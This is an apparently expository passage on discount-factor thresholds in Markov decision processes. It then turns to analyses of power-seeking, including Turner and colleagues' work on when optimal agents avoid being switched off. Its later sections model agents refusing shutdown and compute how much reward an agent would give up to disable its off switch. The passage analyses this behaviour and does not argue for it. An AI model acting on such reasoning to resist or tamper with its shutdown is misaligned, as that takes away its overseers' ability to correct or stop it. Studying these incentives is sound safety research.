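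A policy is d-sensitive optimal if no other policy beats it in any state when we compare the coefficients V₋₁, V₀, …, V_d in order and the first difference decides. With d = −1 this means having the best average reward, and with d = 0 it means having the best bias among the policies with the best average. A Blackwell optimal policy is d-sensitive optimal for every d. Veinott proved that d = m − 2 is enough to guarantee Blackwell optimality, but a lower d may not be. For example, accepting and refusing the contract that costs 1, pays 2 and costs 1 differ only from V₂ onwards, and m − 2 is 2 because there are four states (before the contract, two steps within it, and after it).

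Each d also has a d-sensitive threshold, the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is d-sensitive optimal. It is never higher than the Blackwell threshold, and for the average reward it can be far lower. In 1996 Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed that in deterministic games, where two opponents take turns and nothing happens by chance, 1/(1 − γ) at the average-reward threshold is at most 8Wm³.

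For a single decision maker, the cube has a short derivation. When transitions are deterministic, every policy ends in a cycle of at most m states, so its average reward is a whole number divided by the cycle's length. Two different averages therefore differ by more than 1/m². A policy's value differs from its average reward times 1/(1 − γ) by at most 2Wm, because of the rewards before the cycle and the order of rewards within it. The policy with the better average must therefore be ahead once 1/(1 − γ) times 1/m² exceeds 4Wm, which means an effective horizon above 4Wm³.

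### Whole-number polynomials and their roots

Two policies with the same average reward can be much harder to separate, and random transitions make even the averages harder to separate. In a 2009 paper on games, Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen gave the first bound that covers both difficulties. They wanted the threshold for average reward, but their argument also applies to the Blackwell threshold, and later papers build on the same method.

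At the threshold, two policies have equal value. The difference between their values is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor. When rewards are whole numbers and probabilities are multiples of 1/K, multiplying out the fractions gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and both its degree and its coefficients have known limits. Rewritten in terms of 1 minus the discount factor, this polynomial still has whole-number coefficients with known limits, so it cannot have a positive root arbitrarily close to zero. The threshold therefore cannot be arbitrarily close to 1.

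The simplest version of this fact is Cauchy's bound. Let H be the height of the polynomial, meaning the largest absolute value of its coefficients. If the constant term is zero, divide by a power of ρ until it is not. The constant term is then a non-zero whole number, so its size is at least 1. Now suppose that z is a root between 0 and 1/(2H). The remaining terms add up to at most

H(z + z² + z³ + …) = Hz/(1 − z),

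which is less than 1, so they cannot cancel the constant term. Every positive root is therefore at least 1/(2H).

The equation for the taxi driver's last switch, 91γ² + 1632γ − 1344 = 0, becomes 379 − 1056ρ − 1344ρ² = 0 in terms of the interest rate ρ. Its height is 1,344, so Cauchy's bound gives ρ of at least 1/2688 and γ of at most 0.9996. The actual root is ρ = 0.268. A general formula gives a much weaker bound than Cauchy's does here, because it must cover every polynomial that a model with the same m, W and K could produce.

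Andersson and Miltersen compared all pairs of policies. As Allamigeon and colleagues restate their result, the polynomials have degree up to 2m − 1 and height up to 2W(m!)²4ᵐK^(2m²). *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* lowered the height to 2Wm4ᵐK²ᵐ for decision processes. It used polynomials in γ that are zero at both the threshold and 1, and applied a theorem about the distance between any two roots of a polynomial. The theorem is more general than the problem requires, because only the distance from 1 matters. In both bounds, the number of digits in the guaranteed horizon can grow with the square of the number of states.

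Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, used estimates of only the distance between a root and 1, along with tighter limits on the coefficients. This reduced the number of digits to an amount proportional to m.

### Comparing adjacent policies

In October 2026 Allamigeon and colleagues obtained much smaller polynomials by comparing only adjacent policies. This is enough because the Blackwell threshold is a switch point, and every switch point is a root of the polynomial for some pair of adjacent policies.

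The degree is lower because the reduced cost, Δr + γΔPv, contains the value of only one policy, so clearing its fractions takes one determinant. The difference between the values of two arbitrary policies takes two, so the earlier polynomials had about twice the degree. In the variable ρ, the determinant and the numerator of the reduced cost are both zero at ρ = 0, and dividing the numerator by ρ leaves a polynomial of degree at most m − 1.

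The limit on the coefficients comes from counting forests. Each state has an arrow to each possible next state, weighted by K times the transition probability. A forest consists of some states chosen as roots and one arrow out of every other state, with no cycles. A theorem about such graphs expresses each coefficient of the determinant, apart from a power of K, as the total weight of certain forests. The arrows out of one state have a total weight of at most K, so all forests with the same k non-root states have a total weight of at most Kᵏ. There are C(m, k) ways to choose those k states.

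Adding up the terms of the reduced cost gives a limit of 2WKᵐ⁻¹C(m + 1, k + 2) on the coefficient of ρᵏ. In this scaling, the polynomial for the taxi driver's last switch is 1516 − 4224ρ − 5376ρ², and the limits on its three coefficients are 82,944, 55,296 and 13,824. Cauchy's bound then gives, at the Blackwell threshold,

1/ρ ≤ 4WKᵐ⁻¹C(m + 1, ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

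The taxi problem shows how much the smaller polynomials help.

| Bound | Guaranteed limit on the effective horizon at the last switch |
|---|---|
| Andersson and Miltersen, 2009 | about 10²⁷ trips |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ trips |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 165,889 trips |
| Actual value | 4.7 trips |

Even the best of these bounds is about 35,000 times too large for this model. A driver who relied on it would solve the problem at γ = 0.999994 when 0.8 would be enough. The bound is so large because it has to hold for every model with three states, rewards up to 27 and probabilities in sixteenths, and Howard's example is far from the worst of them.

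For larger models, the guaranteed discount factor is too close to 1 for any method whose running time grows with the horizon. With 100 states, rewards up to 100 and probabilities in whole per cent, the upper bound on 1/ρ is about 8 × 10²²⁹. The running time of linear programming instead depends on the number of digits in γ, and 230 digits are manageable in exact arithmetic. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* uses this to find Blackwell optimal policies in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, whatever the structure of the model. Its own bound needs more digits, but their number is still polynomial in m.

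The bound also holds for two-player games in which the players take turns. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary decision process, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that a bound that holds for all these processes also holds for the game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for these turn-based games, even for the discounted problem when γ has many digits. Miltersen showed in 2011 that if the players move at the same time, the horizon needed for the average reward alone can be doubly exponential in the number of states.

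### A chain of coin flips

Allamigeon and colleagues built a model with a very late last switch to find out how far the bounds could still be improved. An agent starts in a state where it can stay forever with reward 0. It can also take a reward of −(2W − 1) to try to move to the next state of a chain, which succeeds with probability 1/K. From each state after that, it again moves forward with probability 1/K and otherwise returns to the start, until it reaches the last state, which gives a reward of 1 on every step forever.

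With W = 2 and K = 2, the agent pays 3 and needs m − 1 heads in a row. The probability is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ and the reward starts after m − 1 steps, so a single attempt is worth

−3 + (γ/2)ᵐ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

In terms of the interest rate, this is zero when

3 · 2ᵐ⁻¹ρ(1 + ρ)ᵐ⁻² = 1.

The left-hand side rises with ρ, so there is exactly one switch. An agent with an interest rate above the switch point should stay where he is, and one with a lower rate should keep paying until he reaches the end of the chain. With three states, the equation is 12ρ² + 12ρ − 1 = 0, which gives ρ ≈ 0.077.

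| States | Last switch in γ | 1/ρ at the last switch | Largest 1/ρ the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.928 | 12.9 | 192 |
| 10 | 0.9994 | 1,544 | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 0.9999994 | 1.6 million | 1.5 trillion |

With ten states, one attempt in 512 succeeds, so the agent loses 3 × 512 = 1,536 on average before it reaches the last state. A reward of 1 per step adds up to that much only if the agent's horizon is about 1,536 steps.

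In this example the patient choice also has a better average reward, 1 per step against 0, so the threshold for average reward equals the Blackwell threshold. Both come exponentially close to 1 as the chain grows. When all transitions are deterministic, the horizon needed to get the best average reward grows only with the cube of the number of states. But Boros and colleagues had already shown in 2013 that this horizon can grow exponentially when only one state has random transitions.

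An agent that needs only a nearly optimal average reward can often use a discount factor much further from 1. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result for models in which, roughly, the agent can get from any state to any other in an expected H steps. In these models, a discount factor of 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best average. The chain does not meet this condition, because the agent cannot leave its last state.

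The chain shows that the degree limit of m − 1 is exact and that the height limit is correct up to a constant factor. For W = 2 and K = 2, the threshold is a root of 3 · 2ᵐ⁻¹ρ(1 + ρ)ᵐ⁻² − 1, which has degree m − 1. Reversing the order of the coefficients gives 3 · 2ᵐ⁻¹(x + 1)ᵐ⁻² − xᵐ⁻¹. The prime 3 divides every coefficient except the leading one, and 9 does not divide the constant term. By Eisenstein's criterion, this polynomial does not factor into polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients, so the threshold is not a root of any nonzero polynomial of lower degree with whole-number coefficients. The same argument works whenever 2W − 1 is a prime that does not divide K.

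The bound on the threshold itself is less exact. In the chain, 1/ρ is at least (2W − 1)Kᵐ⁻¹, so the factor Kᵐ⁻¹ in the general bound is necessary. With 100 states and probabilities in whole per cent, the horizon required for the chain is about 2 × 10²⁰⁰, so no general formula could reduce the bound from 230 digits to fewer than about 200. Earlier examples, including one by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, required horizons only of order 2ᵐᐟ³ for m states.

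For problems with chance, it remains open whether the bound needs the binomial factor, which grows almost like 2ᵐ. The chain does not produce this factor, because its largest coefficients multiply high powers of ρ and hardly matter when ρ is small. By a refinement of Cauchy's bound due to Allamigeon and colleagues, if the polynomial starts with the term in ρʲ, then 1/ρ is at most 4WKᵐ⁻¹C(m + 1, j + 3). For the chain, j is 0, so the binomial factor grows only with the cube of m. An example that exceeds the chain by an exponential factor would need a j that grows in proportion to m. This can happen if two adjacent policies agree in many coefficients of the expansion, or if chance can carry the agent into one of many separate groups of states that it never leaves.

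The refinement also gives bounds on every d-sensitive threshold. For models with random transitions, Gaubert and colleagues had to assume a single recurring group of states, but these bounds hold without that assumption.

### Problems without chance

If K = 1, every step along the chain is certain, and the example no longer puts the switch so close to 1. With ten states and W = 2, the switch is at γ = 0.887. The factor Kᵐ⁻¹ also disappears from the bounds, which give the following limits for 50 states and rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

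| Requirement | Largest 1/ρ the bound allows |
|---|---|
| Best average reward (d = −1) | 83,300 |
| Best bias as well (d = 0) | about 1 million |
| One more coefficient (d = 1) | 9.4 million |
| Blackwell optimality | 10¹⁵ |

The first entry improves on the 1 million that Zwick and Paterson's formula gives. The last entry is probably far too high, for a reason that involves polynomials. Any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a root between 0 and 1 describes a contract whose payments are its coefficients, and the agent's last switch is the polynomial's largest root below 1. The question is how close to 1 that root can lie when all payments are small.

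An agent is offered a contract with fourteen payments of size 1, one per step. It receives three, makes six, receives three, makes one and receives one. In the first twelve payments, the receipts and the costs have the same total and the same average date, so a patient agent is nearly indifferent to them. Near γ = 1 they are worth about 54(1 − γ)². The last two payments are worth −γ¹²(1 − γ), which shrinks more slowly as γ approaches 1. The two parts cancel at γ = 0.984, so a less patient agent should accept the contract and a more patient one should refuse it. The effective horizon at this switch is 61 steps, although the contract lasts only fourteen.

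The example is a small case of a construction that Peter Borwein and Christopher Pinner published in 1997. It starts from a list of payments that a patient agent barely notices, meaning that its polynomial has a root of high multiplicity at 1. Stretched out in time, the same list becomes much more noticeable, and balancing the stretched copy against the original produces a root very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues extend the construction to payments of size up to W. For infinitely many values of m, they obtain models without chance in which 1/ρ at the last switch exceeds

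W exp(c(m log m)^(1/3))

for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any power of m but much more slowly than 2ᵐ. An earlier example by Asadi and colleagues (2024) had m^(1/5) times the square root of log m in the exponent.

The multiplicity of the root at 1 also limits how late the switch can come. Borwein, Erdélyi and Kós showed in 1999 that a polynomial of degree N with whole-number coefficients of size at most H can have a root at 1 of multiplicity at most of order √(N(1 + log H)). For small payments this is far below N. Two adjacent policies that agree in more than about √(m(1 + log W)) coefficients of the expansion must therefore agree in all of them. In a problem without chance, this many coefficients are enough for Blackwell optimality, whereas Veinott's general result needs about m. With W fixed, the logarithm of 1/ρ at the threshold is then at most of order √m log m, whereas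 the general bound is proportional to m. The same argument yields nothing for problems with chance, because the coefficients can be exponentially large.

Another bound uses the Mahler measure of a polynomial, which is the absolute value of its leading coefficient times the absolute values of all its roots outside the unit circle. A root of a polynomial with small Mahler measure cannot lie very close to 1 unless it equals 1. Gaubert and colleagues introduced this method for the Blackwell threshold, but they relied on a 1995 theorem by Artūras Dubickas whose statement omitted a condition. Allamigeon and colleagues supply the condition and correct the bound. When transitions are deterministic, the corrected bound has the same order as the multiplicity bound for small fixed rewards and is the best available for somewhat larger ones, but Cauchy's bound is as good or better for rewards exponentially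 large in m. With random transitions, the Mahler bound is always worse than Cauchy's.

All these bounds concern the worst case. Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra (2024) instead studied deterministic games with randomly perturbed data, and their bound on the threshold holds with high probability rather than for every game.

For fixed rewards and deterministic transitions, the worst-case exponent is at least of order (m log m)^(1/3) and at most of order √m log m. With m = 1,000 and the constants left out, these are about 19 and 218. Allamigeon and colleagues expect the gap to be hard to close, because that probably requires a better understanding of how many times a polynomial with small coefficients can vanish at 1. They also give a deterministic model that reaches the coefficient limit of 8W, so that limit cannot be lowered. A better bound would have to use more about these polynomials than their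 degree and height (the largest absolute value of a coefficient), or compare policies without using polynomials.

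## Sudden changes in power-seeking as an agent becomes more patient: the argument since 2019

The discount factor also matters in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers argue that highly capable agents would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Others, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, have replied that this fear wrongly attributes human instincts to machines. Alexander Turner and his colleagues turned the dispute into a mathematical question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, first posted in 2019. They asked for how many reward functions it is optimal to keep options open in a given Markov decision process.

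The broadest results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concern the limit as γ approaches 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. If being switched off is one of three or more permanent outcomes, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in a different one. An agent with γ near 0 gives almost no weight to distant options. If raising γ alone makes it optimal for such an agent to avoid being switched off, the change must happen at a switch point, a value of γ where the optimal policy changes.

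### Goals and visit distributions

Rewards in this model depend only on the state, so a goal is a list r with one number for each state. A policy's visit distribution f(γ) lists its discounted visit count for each state from a given start. The policy's value from that start is f(γ)·r, the sum over all states of the discounted visit count times the reward.

For a fixed γ, each policy gives a point in a space with one dimension per state, and the optimal policy for the reward vector r is the one whose point lies farthest in the direction of r. As γ rises, the points move smoothly while r stays fixed. The optimal policy switches at values of γ where a different policy's point becomes the farthest in that direction.

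For any fixed reward function r, f(γ)·r is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the finiteness theorem implies that each reward function has finitely many switch points, possibly none. The theorem does not relate the switch points of different reward functions.

Turner and his colleagues wanted a definition of "most goals" that does not require guessing which goals are likely. They take any reward function and form a family of reward functions by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if, in every such family, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative.

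### An agent that can be switched off

Suppose an agent chooses once between two states. In the "off" state it receives x on every step for ever. In the "on" state it receives y once and then moves to one of k permanent states, the best of which pays Z per step. Apart from the visit to the starting state, which is the same either way, going off is worth x/(1 − γ) and staying on is worth y + γZ/(1 − γ), both counted from the next step. Multiplying by 1 − γ shows that staying on is optimal when

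(1 − γ)y + γZ > x.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of y and Z that moves from y to Z as γ goes from 0 to 1. With x = 0.6, y = 0.2 and Z = 0.9, it equals 0.2 + 0.7γ, which reaches 0.6 at γ = 4/7, or about 0.57. The agent therefore lets itself be switched off at γ = 0.57 but not at γ = 0.58. The optimal policy changes only once, because the differences between the two reward streams change sign only once.

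Greater patience can also make the agent switch from staying on to being off. With x = 0.5, y = 0.9 and Z = 0.3, the agent stays on to get one good reward when γ is below 2/3. Above 2/3 it prefers to be off, because it gives more weight to the poor rewards that come later.

To see how common each pattern is, we can draw all the rewards independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, with k = 3. All orderings of x, y and the three permanent rewards are then equally likely.

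- The off reward x is the highest of the five with probability 1/5. These agents never stay on.
- It is higher than all three permanent rewards with probability 1/4. Taking away the 1/5 leaves 1/20 for the order Z < x < y, in which the agent stays on only while it is impatient.
- It is higher than y with probability 1/2. Taking away the 1/5 leaves 3/10 for the order y < x < Z, in which the agent starts to stay on as γ rises.
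- The remaining 45 per cent have x below both y and Z and stay on at every γ.

With three permanent states, 35 per cent of agents switch at some γ, and six out of seven of those switch towards staying on. These percentages depend only on the order of the rewards, so they are the same whenever all the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. With 100 permanent states, 49 per cent of agents switch to staying on at some γ, 1 per cent never stay on, and only about one in 10,000 switches the other way. Half of all agents stay on at γ = 0, however many permanent states there are.

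### Each agent jumps, but the proportion changes smoothly

When x is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it lies below a given number in that range is the number itself. The share of agents that stay on is therefore the average of (1 − γ)y + γZ. The average of y is 1/2 and the average of Z, the best of three draws, is 3/4, so the share is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 0.5 + 0.25γ.

It rises in a straight line from 50 to 75 per cent, although not one of the agents changes gradually.

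The line is straight because the switch points are spread evenly. For given y and Z, an agent switches if x falls between them, and it does so at γ = (x − y)/(Z − y). Since x is equally likely to be anywhere between y and Z, the switch point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Wherever γ starts, raising it by 0.01 makes 0.30 per cent of agents switch to staying on and 0.05 per cent switch away from it, a net change of 0.25 per cent.

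The equation x = (1 − γ)y + γZ describes a boundary in the space of goals. The boundary moves smoothly as γ rises, and an agent reaches a switch point, where its behaviour changes, when the boundary reaches its goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves two corresponding results for every finite model and every continuous distribution over goals. The probability that a randomly drawn goal has a switch point at any particular γ is zero, and the share of goals for which a given policy is optimal is continuous in γ.

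The smooth curve depends on the assumption of a continuous distribution. Of a thousand agents with random goals, about 643 would stay on at γ = 0.57 and 645 at γ = 0.58. If all thousand are instead copies of the agent with rewards 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, none stay on at 0.57 and all of them do at 0.58. A smooth curve for a varied population is therefore no evidence that any one system will change gradually, and a sudden change in one system is no evidence that agents in general change at the same γ.

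*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also defines the power of a state as a number, which is continuous in γ in every model. It is the average, over goals, of the best value an agent can get from the state, excluding the state's own reward and multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ to put it on the scale of one reward. With uniform rewards, the off state has power 1/2 and the on state 3/4, at every γ. Staying on is therefore the power-seeking action at every discount factor, including those at which an agent with a particular goal prefers to be off. The sudden change is in whether a given agent takes the action that leads to more power.

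An action that leads to more power can be optimal for fewer goals. The same paper includes a small model in which, at γ = 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn goals and the second for two thirds, because going to the higher-power state is a detour for most goals.

### Why the options must lie behind a delay

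In deterministic models, the thesis gives an exact test for whether any goal can make the best action in a state s change with γ. The agent must be able to move from s to two states, a and b, and from b directly to a state c that it cannot reach directly from a. In addition, at least one of two things must be true:

- the agent cannot move directly from s to c;
- the agent can neither stay in a nor move from a to b.

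The shutdown example passes the test in two ways. If a is off, b is on and c is a permanent state, the first condition holds because the agent cannot skip the on state, and this allows switches towards staying on. If a is on, and b and c are both off, the second condition holds because the agent can neither remain in the on state nor go from there to off, and this allows the opposite switches. Relaxing these restrictions removes the switches one kind at a time.

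| What the agent can do | Avoids off at every γ | Starts to avoid off as γ rises | Stops avoiding off as γ rises | Never avoids off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example as described | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Can also remain in the on state | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Can also go straight to the permanent states | 75% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Can do both | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, patience makes no difference, and four in five agents avoid shutdown even when γ is close to 0. An incentive to avoid shutdown therefore requires patience only when the benefits of staying on come later than the benefits of being off.

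The switch point also depends on the length of the delay. If the agent must spend ten steps in the on state at reward y, then γ¹⁰ replaces γ in the formula, and the agent with rewards 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 switches at γ = 0.946 instead of 0.571. Dividing one step of the original model into ten shorter ones has the same effect, so the switch point depends on what counts as a step, as it did for the taxi driver.

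The thesis lists several kinds of goals that have no switch points in deterministic models. One example is a goal that rewards only one state, since the agent should always take the shortest route there. With random transitions, such a goal can have a switch point. Suppose one action reaches the rewarded state at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails, while another reaches it for certain but one step later. The first action is better below γ = 1/2 and the second is better above it. Reversing the sign of every reward can also create a switch point. If x = 0.6, y = 0.8 and the permanent states have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent stays on at every γ, but with the signs reversed it stays on only above γ = 2/7.

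The thesis also contains three conjectures about switches, and at least two of them are false. One is that if some goal has a switch point in a given model, then almost all goals do. The shutdown example is a counterexample, because 65 per cent of its goals have none. Another is that the number of switches for any goal is at most of the order of m² for m states. The decision processes built from Carstensen's graphs have more switches than any fixed power of m, even when each reward has its own state, as Turner's model requires. The third is that two visit distributions can change order at most m − 1 times. Allamigeon and colleagues proved this in 2026 for adjacent policies, but not for all pairs.

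### What holds at every discount factor, and what holds only in the limit

One of the main theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that the more flexible of two actions tends to be optimal at every γ if the environment has a strict symmetry. Once two sets of states have exchanged labels, every course of events that can follow the less flexible action must match one, with the same timing, that can follow the more flexible action. In the proof, whenever a goal favours the less flexible action, exchanging the same labels in the goal produces one that favours the more flexible action. So at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the more flexible action as favour the less flexible one.

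The basic shutdown example lacks this symmetry. An agent that goes off receives the same reward on every step, starting with the next one. An agent that stays on must first pass through the on state, so it has no matching sequence of states. If it could remain in the on state, swapping the labels "on" and "off" would make the two sequences match. This is the second row of the table, where the share that stays on is 0.5 + 0.3γ.

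Without the symmetry, the result can fail at low discount factors. For example, the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.8, 0.35 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Going off is optimal for 66 of these assignments, a majority, at γ = 0.3, but for only 30 when γ is close enough to 1.

The theorem about permanent outcomes needs much less symmetry, because it doesn't depend on the states the agent passes through on the way. Turner and his colleagues illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but replacing the usual score with all possible goals. In the position they show, a ghost catches Pac-Man at once if he goes left, which leaves a single "game over" state, while the other directions can lead to thousands of permanent outcomes. For most goals, it is therefore optimal not to go left. The proof covers only agents that maximise average reward.

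The patience needed to come near that limit depends on the model. In the shutdown example with uniform rewards, the share of agents whose optimal policy will still switch as γ rises is 0.35(1 − γ), which is 3.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.35 per cent at γ = 0.99. With ten steps in the on state, it is still 3.3 per cent at γ = 0.99. The share never reaches zero below γ = 1, because some goals make Z only slightly larger than x, and an agent with such a goal acts on the difference only when γ is very close to 1.

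The 2019 paper left the connection between the limit and a γ just below 1 to later work. It showed that power is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power in the limit also does so for γ close enough to 1. The continuity theorem in the thesis adds a similar statement about optimal behaviour, since a share that is continuous up to γ = 1 cannot change abruptly as γ approaches 1. Neither result gives a bound on how close γ must be to 1.

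### Moving an optimal policy to another discount factor

A change in rewards can exactly offset a change in patience, as an earlier section mentioned. Proposition E.30 of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows how to construct the new rewards for any other discount factor γ* above 0, and the optimal values also stay the same. The recipe for the new reward of a state s is

r*(s) = V(s) − γ* × maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′),

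where V is the optimal value under the old rewards and the old γ.

Moving the last term to the left-hand side gives the Bellman equation for the new rewards at γ*, and V satisfies it by construction. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so V is also the optimal value of the new problem. In both problems, the reward of the current state is the same for every action, so the optimal actions are those that lead to the highest expected V on the next step. The optimal policies are therefore the same.

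Suppose the agent has x = 0.6, y = 0.2 and Z = 0.9, and two other permanent states have rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. At γ = 0.9, the off state has value 6, the on state 8.3 and the best permanent state 9, so the agent stays on. To reproduce this at γ* = 0.5, the recipe assigns a reward of 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the off state, 8.3 − 0.5 × 9 = 3.8 to the on state and 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to the best permanent state. Dividing every reward by five makes them easier to compare with the original rewards and doesn't change the optimal policy.

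| State | Rewards that keep the agent on at γ = 0.9 | Rewards that do the same at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Permanent states | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 |

Of these states, only the on state needs a new reward. With the old rewards and γ = 0.5, the agent would turn off, since staying on is worth an average of 0.55 per step, compared with 0.6 for turning off. With a reward of 0.76 in the on state, the agent stays on.

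It follows that the set of policies that can be uniquely optimal for some goal is the same at every γ between 0 and 1. Changing γ makes a difference only if the rewards stay fixed. A low γ is not a safeguard by itself, because for some goals even a very impatient agent refuses to be switched off. In the example with uniform rewards, lowering γ from near 1 to 0 reduces the share that stays on from 75 to 50 per cent.

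The proposition also limits what an observer can conclude from a sudden refusal. An agent with γ = 0.5 starts to stay on when the reward of the on state passes 0.3, and it then behaves exactly like an agent whose γ has passed 4/7. An observer can tell the two apart only by knowing the rewards, so the method of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues for inferring γ from behaviour requires them.

### How much depends on the choice of goals

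Turner and his colleagues concede in a footnote, and again in their discussion, that real designers don't choose reward functions at random. Their counting weights every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although people may be far more likely to write down some than others, and designers usually try to write a good one. They answer that it may be hard to find rearrangements that give no incentive to seek power in harmful ways. This is a reasonable worry, but a count of goals can't settle it, because it doesn't account for how people choose among them.

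In the shutdown example with y = 0.2 and Z = 0.9, the minimum x that makes the agent accept being switched off rises with γ, from 0.55 at γ = 0.5 to 0.83 at γ = 0.9. A designer who sets x to 0.6 and tests the agent at γ = 0.5 will see it accept shutdown, but the agent will refuse if the designer then raises γ to 0.9. Setting x above both y and Z makes the agent accept shutdown at every γ, but then it would rather be off than do anything useful. Just beyond the switch point, at γ = 0.58, raising x from 0.6 to only 0.607 is enough to make the agent accept shutdown again.

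Even when goals are random, the share depends on how rewards are distributed. For uniform rewards, it follows the straight line 0.5 + 0.25γ. For any other continuous distribution with independent draws, it still starts at 50 per cent and ends at 75 per cent, but it can differ from that line in between. Two extreme cases show by how much.

If the rewards differ from each other by orders of magnitude, the weighted average of y and Z is roughly the larger of the two, up to a factor that hardly matters. The agent stays on whenever either y or Z is larger than x, which is true for 80 per cent of goals at any γ that isn't very close to 0 or 1. If instead all rewards are nearly equal to some maximum and their shortfalls differ by orders of magnitude, the larger shortfall dominates the average. The agent then stays on only if both y and Z are larger than x, which is true for 45 per cent of goals.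 Greater patience in this second case first lowers the share of goals for which the agent stays on, from 50 to about 45 per cent, and raises it to 75 per cent only as γ comes close to 1.

The thesis proves a more general version of this point with a small model in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. If the probability that a reward lies below t is t² instead of t, one of the two actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20, which is 1/2 at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and about 0.54 at γ = 1/2. So the structure of a model doesn't always determine which action is optimal for more goals, even when the rewards of all states are drawn from the same distribution.

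One could also object that an agent that is off should receive nothing, whatever its goal, so x should be 0 rather than random. Suppose x = 0, the other rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and there are three permanent states. Then 44 per cent of agents stay on at every γ, 44 per cent start to stay on as γ rises, 6 per cent stop staying on as γ rises, and 6 per cent never stay on. Near γ = 1, 87.5 per cent stay on, which is more than when x is random. Setting x to 0 strengthens the case for a jump towards staying on, because more agents make that jump and a smaller fraction of all jumps go the other way.

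The finiteness theorem holds in all these versions, but it does not show whether a particular goal has a switch, at what discount factor it occurs or in which direction it goes. These depend on the rewards, the delays and the length of a step. The theorem also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, which trained systems rarely are. Turner and his colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorems, and add that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

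### When the discount factor itself changes over time

The agents discussed so far have a fixed discount factor. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study an agent whose discount factor changes over time. At each step, the agent applies the current factor to its whole future, as if the factor would never change again. They suggest that people may be like this if they start out impatient and give more weight to the future as they grow older.

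An agent whose discount factor γ changes over time may abandon its own plans. In one example, it can receive 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start, γ is 0.95, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and the agent plans to wait for the 110. One step later, γ has fallen to 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and the agent chooses the 100. With a constant γ of either 0.95 or 0.75, it would never change its mind. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only discounting at a constant rate always avoids this conflict.

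The switch point for this choice is 100/110, or about 0.909, which lies between the two discount factors. In general, if the discount factor drifts without reaching a switch point, the same policy remains optimal for every later version of the agent. Here, a drop from 0.92 to 0.90 would change the optimal policy, although a larger drop from 0.95 to 0.92 would not.

Gan and colleagues therefore treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its later selves. They look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a sequence of policies in which the choice at every step and in every state is the best response to what the later selves will do. In one of their examples, the first player has γ = 0.1 and all later ones have γ = 0.8. An agent with a constant γ of 0.1 would stay where it is, while one with a constant γ of 0.8 would move to a second state. In equilibrium, the first player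 instead moves to a third state, which gives a reward of 4 at once and 3 on every step afterwards, because if it stayed, the next player would make a move that gives no reward at first.

The same reasoning applies to the agent that can be switched off. Suppose the choice between on and off comes one step from now, with x = 0.6, y = 0.2 and Z = 0.9. The agent has γ = 0.8 now and will have γ = 0.4 when the choice comes. It now prefers to stay on, but knows that it will then accept being switched off. At γ = 0.8, staying on is worth 3.8 and being switched off is worth 3, both valued at the time of the choice. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.8 × (3.8 − 3) = 0.64 in reward now to disable the off switch. An agent whose γ remained at 0.8 would give up nothing, because it could rely on itself to choose to stay on. In this example, a planned reduction in patience makes the agent more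 willing to interfere with its own shutdown before the reduction happens.

If γ is instead 0.4 today and 0.8 tomorrow, today's agent prefers to be switched off but expects to refuse later. It would give up as much as 0.08 in reward to make the shutdown certain.

Gan and colleagues reprove the finiteness theorem and use it to show how such a game can settle on one policy. If the sequence of discount factors converges to a limit that is not a switch point, then from some step onwards all the factors lie in the same interval. The players from that step on can all use one policy, and the choices of the earlier players follow by working backwards. If the limit is a switch point, the factors may keep crossing it forever. This argument then no longer guarantees an equilibrium that settles on one policy, but an approximate one still exists, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε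 by changing its choice, because so close to a switch point it hardly matters which of the competing policies the later players use.

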